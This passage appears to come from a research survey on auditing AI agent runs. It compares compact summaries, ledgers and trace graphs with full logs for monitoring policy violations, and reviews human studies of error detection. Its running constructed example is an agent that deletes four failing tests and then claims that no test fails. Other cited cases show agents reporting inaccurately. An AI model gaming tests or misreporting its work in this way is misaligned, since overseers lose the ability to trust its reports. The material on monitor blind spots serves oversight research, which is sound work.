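| Script's list | 0.802 | 0.624 | 0.963 | 0.496 |
| Whole trajectory | 0.881 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 0.823 |

The script did best on single actions in τ-bench, whose logs include the details of each call. That comparison overstates its advantage, because in half of those runs the text given to the writer and the rereading model left out the calls. On SHADE-Arena, where the logs don't store those details, the script did worse than both kinds of ledger. It also omits the user's messages, and it was no better than guessing on the combined τ-bench policies.

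Narrative ledgers did well on combined policies partly because they kept more details. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledger included that detail with the action in 71 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for the structured ledger. Training the writer on examples raised the structured ledger's rate to 57 percent. Most omissions happened when the writer replaced repeated actions with a count. One structured ledger combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending policy.

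Another test set purchase limits one cent above or one cent below the largest purchase in a run. The reader judged both limits correctly in all five pairs with the narrative ledger, in three with the structured ledger, and in one with the trained version. Five pairs are too few for a reliable ranking, but whether a purchase exceeds such a limit is the same kind of question as whether a run cost 41 dollars or 49.

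A qualitative summary, with its intervals and counts, has a more limited vocabulary than any of these records, so it would probably do worse than a structured ledger on rules about particular amounts or recipients, although nobody seems to have measured this. A sensible compromise would be to describe the run with qualitative states and attach the exact details to each change. In the constructed run, the arrow from q2 to q4 could be labelled with the names of the four deleted tests, the command that deleted them, and the spending before and after ($31 and $41). A script could copy most of this from the log, and the run has only six moves to annotate.

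### Evidence the ledgers missed

Ledgers did poorly when a violation depended on what a message said. A note that the agent emailed a colleague is little help if it omits the home address in the email. The narrative ledger's average AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.685 for rereading, across two policies, one against sending people's private information to others and one against unrequested transactions or data sharing. The ledger reader gave the lowest possible suspicion score to 36 of the 43 runs that violated the privacy policy.

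The ledgers also did worse than rereading when outputs were long. On 159 computer-use trajectories, where most of the text is file contents and command output, the narrative ledger scored 0.770 and rereading scored 0.896. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 20 attacks that rereading caught but the structured ledger's reader missed. In eight, the ledger omitted the evidence, which in one case was a falsified salary. In six, the ledger included the evidence but the reader overlooked it, so some of these failures came from poor reading rather than lost information. Adding the actions that changed something, with their full results, recovered about three quarters of the structured ledger's shortfall, but the reader then had to process 14,900 tokens, compared with 16,800 for the whole trajectory.

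Many ledgers also omitted who performed an action. In τ²-bench, customers can change settings on their own phones, and by an approximate count, 237 of 300 narrative ledgers included a customer's action without attributing it to the customer. One policy forbade the agent to turn on international roaming. In 14 runs that complied with this policy, the ledger included the customer's change to the roaming setting without identifying who made it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these runs and none of the other 247 compliant runs. A qualitative state that changes from "roaming off" to "roaming on" has the same defect unless the map also records who made the change.

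If a fact is missing from the ledger, every later check will miss it too, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original trajectories. They didn't test agents that deliberately try to make the writer leave something out. Wrong labels can also mislead an auditor, even when the vocabulary is adequate.

### What an agent needs and what an auditor needs

An auditor might hope to reuse the compact notes that some agents keep for themselves. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, studied how small such notes can be. They replace the agent's full history with a state that a short program updates at every step:

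sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the new state, oₜ the latest observation, aₜ₋₁ the action before it, and φ the program. A language model proposes versions of φ, and a search looks for versions that use less text while keeping the agent's success rate within 10 percent of its rate with the full history.

The agents worked on household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld, both text-based simulations. On 254 new tasks, each attempted three times, they succeeded 81.9 percent of the time with the compact state and 80.2 percent with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best programs cut the agent's input by 71 percent in ALFWorld, 57 percent in ScienceWorld, and 95 percent on a longer navigation task. But for two of the ten kinds of task, the search found nothing better than a list of the latest 40 steps.

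The programs save so much space because they discard whatever the agent no longer needs. Under the search instructions, the language model had to remove fields once they stopped being useful. In the task of finding an object, cooling it and putting it away, the resulting program deletes the list of places searched as soon as the agent has the object. This doesn't harm the agent, but if the user had told it to stay out of a certain cupboard, an auditor would want to see the deleted list.

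Chittepu and colleagues count a state as sufficient if the agent still succeeds about as often, even if it behaves differently along the way. An auditor needs a state that preserves the verdict on each rule, and two sets of runs with the same success rate can have completely different verdicts.

Some information matters only to the agent or only to the auditor. When Chittepu and colleagues hid the agent's notes on which objects were already clean, success on the cleaning task fell from 73 percent to 4 percent, because the agent kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps. Hiding the notes about the goal made no measurable difference, since the prompt already contained the task. However, an auditor who had only the state would need those notes to judge whether the agent had done what the user asked.

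φ is an ordinary program, so a person can read it and see what it throws away, which would suit auditing well. An abstraction map written as fixed rules has the same advantage, while a ledger omits whatever a language model happened to leave out of each run.

### Links back to the log

The obvious remedy is to use the summary alongside the full log. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an automated safety judge. It compresses a trajectory into 16 lists of numbers, which no person could read, but the judge still receives the whole trajectory as its main input. On three safety benchmarks, it was more accurate than every method it was compared with. Putting a written summary and the log in one prompt is less reliable. When Nagarajan and colleagues added the full action log to their narrative ledgers, accuracy improved on the computer-use tasks but fell on two of the policy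 sets.

A person can use links to open only the relevant parts. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, unrelated to the policy study, that builds a graph of an agent's session. A program copies records from the transcript to form the bottom layer. A language model groups these records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, and then groups the evidence into phases of work, such as inspecting or validating. Typed arrows show, for example, that a command produced a file or that a test result supports a claim. A reviewer starts from one of the agent's claims and follows the arrows back to the original records.

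In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that it had not handled missing nodes, added a check and another test, and ran the tests again. In its final report, the agent mentioned only one passing run. The trajectory graph showed the two stages separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which part of the function.

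Kim, Miao and Liu warn that everything built on the copied records is a model's interpretation, which can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the records visible and treat the graph as an aid. The case studies didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph.

Links also help only if the reader knows which ones to open. At the end of the constructed run, the agent claims that no test fails, and its evidence is the last test report, which shows no failures. The deletion doesn't support the claim, so a reviewer who follows only the supporting arrows may never reach it. If the summary includes the total number of tests, the drop below 300 gives the reviewer a reason to look further, and a link there would lead to the deletion.

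If an agent deletes tests in one run out of a hundred and the summaries don't show it, an auditor who picks logs at random will have to read a hundred, on average, to find one such run.

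## Whether people find errors better with such summaries

A summary can contain the right facts and still fail if its reader overlooks them. Language models read the policy ledgers in the previous section, so those results may not hold for people. No published study seems to have tested a summary made of landmarks, signs and qualitative states on human readers. Several studies have tested similar formats, such as flowcharts, trees, timelines and checklists of an agent's run. Some measure how fast people work, and others measure how well people understand the run, how confident they feel or how many errors they find.

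People rarely read whole logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who said they oversee agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. It also cites a small study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

The most thorough evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

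In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and checked the results. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

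In the pizza failure, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the log, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. A summary computed from that log would have contained the same error.

### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The flowchart had a node for each important action and arrows for their order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the conditions for a correct answer, such as a search limited to Fridays, and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. The full trace was always available.

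Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. For each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so only six judgments separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own tasks, some of which may have been harder than others. The specification took the longest to use. Its readers went back to the full trace eight times, and the flowchart's readers did so four times. Some of the specification's advantage may come from this extra checking.

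### Why a reasonable process misled people

The flowchart is the closest of the three to a trace graph, so its poor result matters here. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

A flowchart can show that an agent went to the right website, searched it and compared the results. But if the agent misread a price or skipped a filter, the error is inside one of those steps, and the node can look the same as if the agent had made no mistake. Readers also compared the process with what they would have done themselves, and an agent that follows the obvious plan carelessly would still match.

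Seeing evidence also reassured participants. Some accepted wrong answers because the display had something to support every criterion they could think of, and several didn't open all the screenshots. The specification may have done better because it starts from the requirements the answer must meet and can show what the agent failed to find. But participants complained that it gave too little context, and some struggled to connect it to the agent's actions.

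The constructed test-repair example could mislead a reader in the same way. The agent edits code, runs the tests and edits again, as a careful programmer would. The qualitative path includes the total number of tests, but a reader who skims it sees failures fall to none and spending stay under the cap, which also looks reasonable.

Graphs sometimes help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a language model's written reasoning in four formats, and they were best at judging the reasoning and locating the faulty step with an interactive graph. That graph displays the text of the faulty step, but a flowchart of a browser run may hide the fault if it is a detail on a web page that the flowchart reduces to "search the site".

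### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a small correction for sample size. For example, people who caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary interface and 230 with the new one. The difference of 41 seconds, divided by a spread of about 62, is 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

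| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

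Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely. The gain in speed is therefore uncertain, and the gain in accuracy even more so. Correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 of 48. The published averages are consistent with people catching 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one caught no additional errors. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers, since people rejected two of these with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

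The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary interface, people's confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a hesitant "yes" was a reason to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so hesitation no longer suggested an error.

The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers made the annotations by hand and marked a requirement as completed whenever the agent reported in its trace that it was, even if the report was false. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. However, the study may understate the value of the new interface, because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task, which they would probably not do in everyday work.

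### Studies that favor structured views

Other studies have found larger benefits. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with failed actions in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions on excerpts from real coding sessions, five with the diagram and five with the ordinary terminal output. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With the diagram, people took 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7, and answered 95 percent correctly instead of 76 percent.

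This is the best evidence that a structured view can improve accuracy as well as speed. But anyone asked what caused an error already knows there is one, while an auditor usually has to find that out. Red marks also help only with actions that visibly fail. In the constructed run, the command that deleted the four tests worked as intended, so it wouldn't be marked red.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that shows a run as an activity feed, a timeline and a stream of terminal commands. Eight people answered questions about how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong. With this interface they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing dashboard. One participant scored 50 percent with the dashboard, which explains part of the accuracy gap. The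 questions told people where to look, so the test measured how easily they could look things up.

Of the tools that have been tested on people, the graph viewer by Jyu and colleagues is the most similar to a trace graph. Five participants searched sets of 25 coding runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. They gave 2 correct answers in 25 attempts with a command-line viewer, and 21 with the graphs. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have improved their results with the graphs. The tasks also suited graphs, which make repetition easy to see. This would help an auditor find an agent stuck in a loop, but none of the tasks required judging whether the agent had done anything wrong.

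*Atlas* (Suh and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the earlier system of the same name that learns state machines, displays a long research run as a tree that includes the directions the agent postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one with the tree and one with a chat window and a document viewer. They gave the tree a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary view, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with the tree. Both views contained the same information, so arranging it differently was enough to change how well people felt they understood it. But Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these self-reports don't establish better verification.

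Six of the participants then used the system in their own work for about a week. One of them had believed from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset. This is a single case, but an auditor would want to find this kind of error.

| Study | People | Speed | Comprehension | Confidence and other self-reports | Errors found |
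|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | Slightly faster | Not tested separately | More confident, even when wrong | 13 of 24 with either interface |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 44 against 100 seconds | 95% against 76% | None in this test | Included in the comprehension score |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 90 against 145 seconds | 93% against 80% | Less effort and frustration | Not tested separately |
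| Jyu and colleagues | 5 | Three finished within 10 minutes, against none | 21 against 2 of 25 searches | Preferred the graph | Not tested |
| Suh and colleagues | 14 | Same time limit for both | Self-reports only | Clearer decisions, less workload | Not tested |

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A clear layout helps people answer a question they've been given, but it may also make them think nothing is wrong when they have to judge that for themselves. The studies also used different tasks, agents and comparison interfaces, so the difference in results could have other causes.

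### Do people think in qualitative terms?

One argument for qualitative summaries is that they resemble the way people think. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In 72 of 144 successful runs, players described at least one rule of the game qualitatively. For instance, one player realized that an enemy was following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it was.

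The same kind of description appeared in only 17 of 119 successful runs by language models. The models' records also contained exact figures, such as a downward movement of six pixels or a patrol that repeated every eight moves.

This study supports the argument only weakly. It shows that people often use coarse descriptions when they explore something new, and that such descriptions can be good enough to act on. But "qualitative" here means only that the player left out some of the conditions, timing or amounts. The players didn't use landmarks or signs in any formal sense. They were also describing games they were playing, not reading summaries of someone else's actions. The study includes only people who won, so it can't show whether qualitative thinkers win more often. Part of the gap between people and models may also come from comparing people's speech with a model's written notes.

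The finding also suggests a risk that a reader comfortable with "failures fall to zero" will not ask for the detail it omits, such as how many tests remain.

### An audit sheet for the test repair

The sheet below illustrates how a qualitative summary of the constructed run might look to an auditor. No study has tested it. It assumes that the map tracks passing tests as well as failing tests, total tests and spending.

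| Item | Entry | Evidence to open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | No test fails, and spending stayed under $50 | Final message |
| Requirement: all 300 original tests pass | Contradicted: only 296 tests remain | Test reports at steps 210 and 260 |
| Requirement: the user agreed to any deletion | Unknown: the map has no variable for this | User's messages and record of approvals |
| Requirement: spending stays within $50 | Completed: $44 | Billing record at step 300 |
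| Sign pattern that breaks expectations, steps 210 to 260 | Expected: failing −, total 0, passing +. Observed: failing −, total −, passing 0 | All file changes between these steps, with the names of the four deleted tests |
| Landmarks crossed, steps 0 to 90 | Spending leaves $0; failures drop below 12 | Billing record and test report at step 90 |
| Landmarks crossed, steps 210 to 260 | Failures reach 0; total drops below 300; spending passes $40 | Test reports and billing record |
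| States visited | q0, q1, q2, q3, q2, q4, q5 | Log at each checkpoint |
| Not settled | Whether the deletion came before spending passed $40 | Times of the commands and charges |

The order of the rows is based on the experiments. The requirements come near the top because the specification helped people catch the most errors. The path through the states comes near the bottom because a sensible-looking process reassured people who should have kept checking. "Unknown" is a separate entry because participants wanted to see what the agent had failed to find. Every "completed" entry includes a number from the harness because a bare check mark may have made people too confident.

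The links matter because most of a log is usually irrelevant to the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that, on average, a person needed only 3.09 of 12.26 steps to verify the result. Their tool picks out the web pages that support an answer and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and searches. In a test with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort they spent on tasks they completed correctly. But the tool found only 86.3 percent of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and the annotators excluded failed attempts, which an auditor may need to see. The sheet therefore links to every file change in the suspicious interval, not only those that a program selects as relevant.

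The row for broken expectations depends on which expectations someone chose. The rule used here is that a repair should reduce failing tests and increase passing tests without changing the total. It flags one of the run's six stretches between checkpoints. A rule that passing tests should rise whenever the agent spends money would flag four, three of them harmless. The narrower rule can also raise a false alarm, because removing outdated tests with the user's approval can produce the same signs.

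A fair test of the sheet would give people a mix of sound and faulty runs without telling them which are faulty. Some faults should involve things the map doesn't track, to see whether a tidy sheet makes readers overlook them. The test should compare the sheet with the ordinary log and a short prose summary, and record errors caught, false alarms, time and confidence separately.

Such an experiment would also need more participants than most of these studies had. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 54 percent of faults with the log. If the sheet would raise this to 75 percent, then by a standard calculation an experiment needs about 80 judgments of faulty runs for each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, compared with the 24 in that study.
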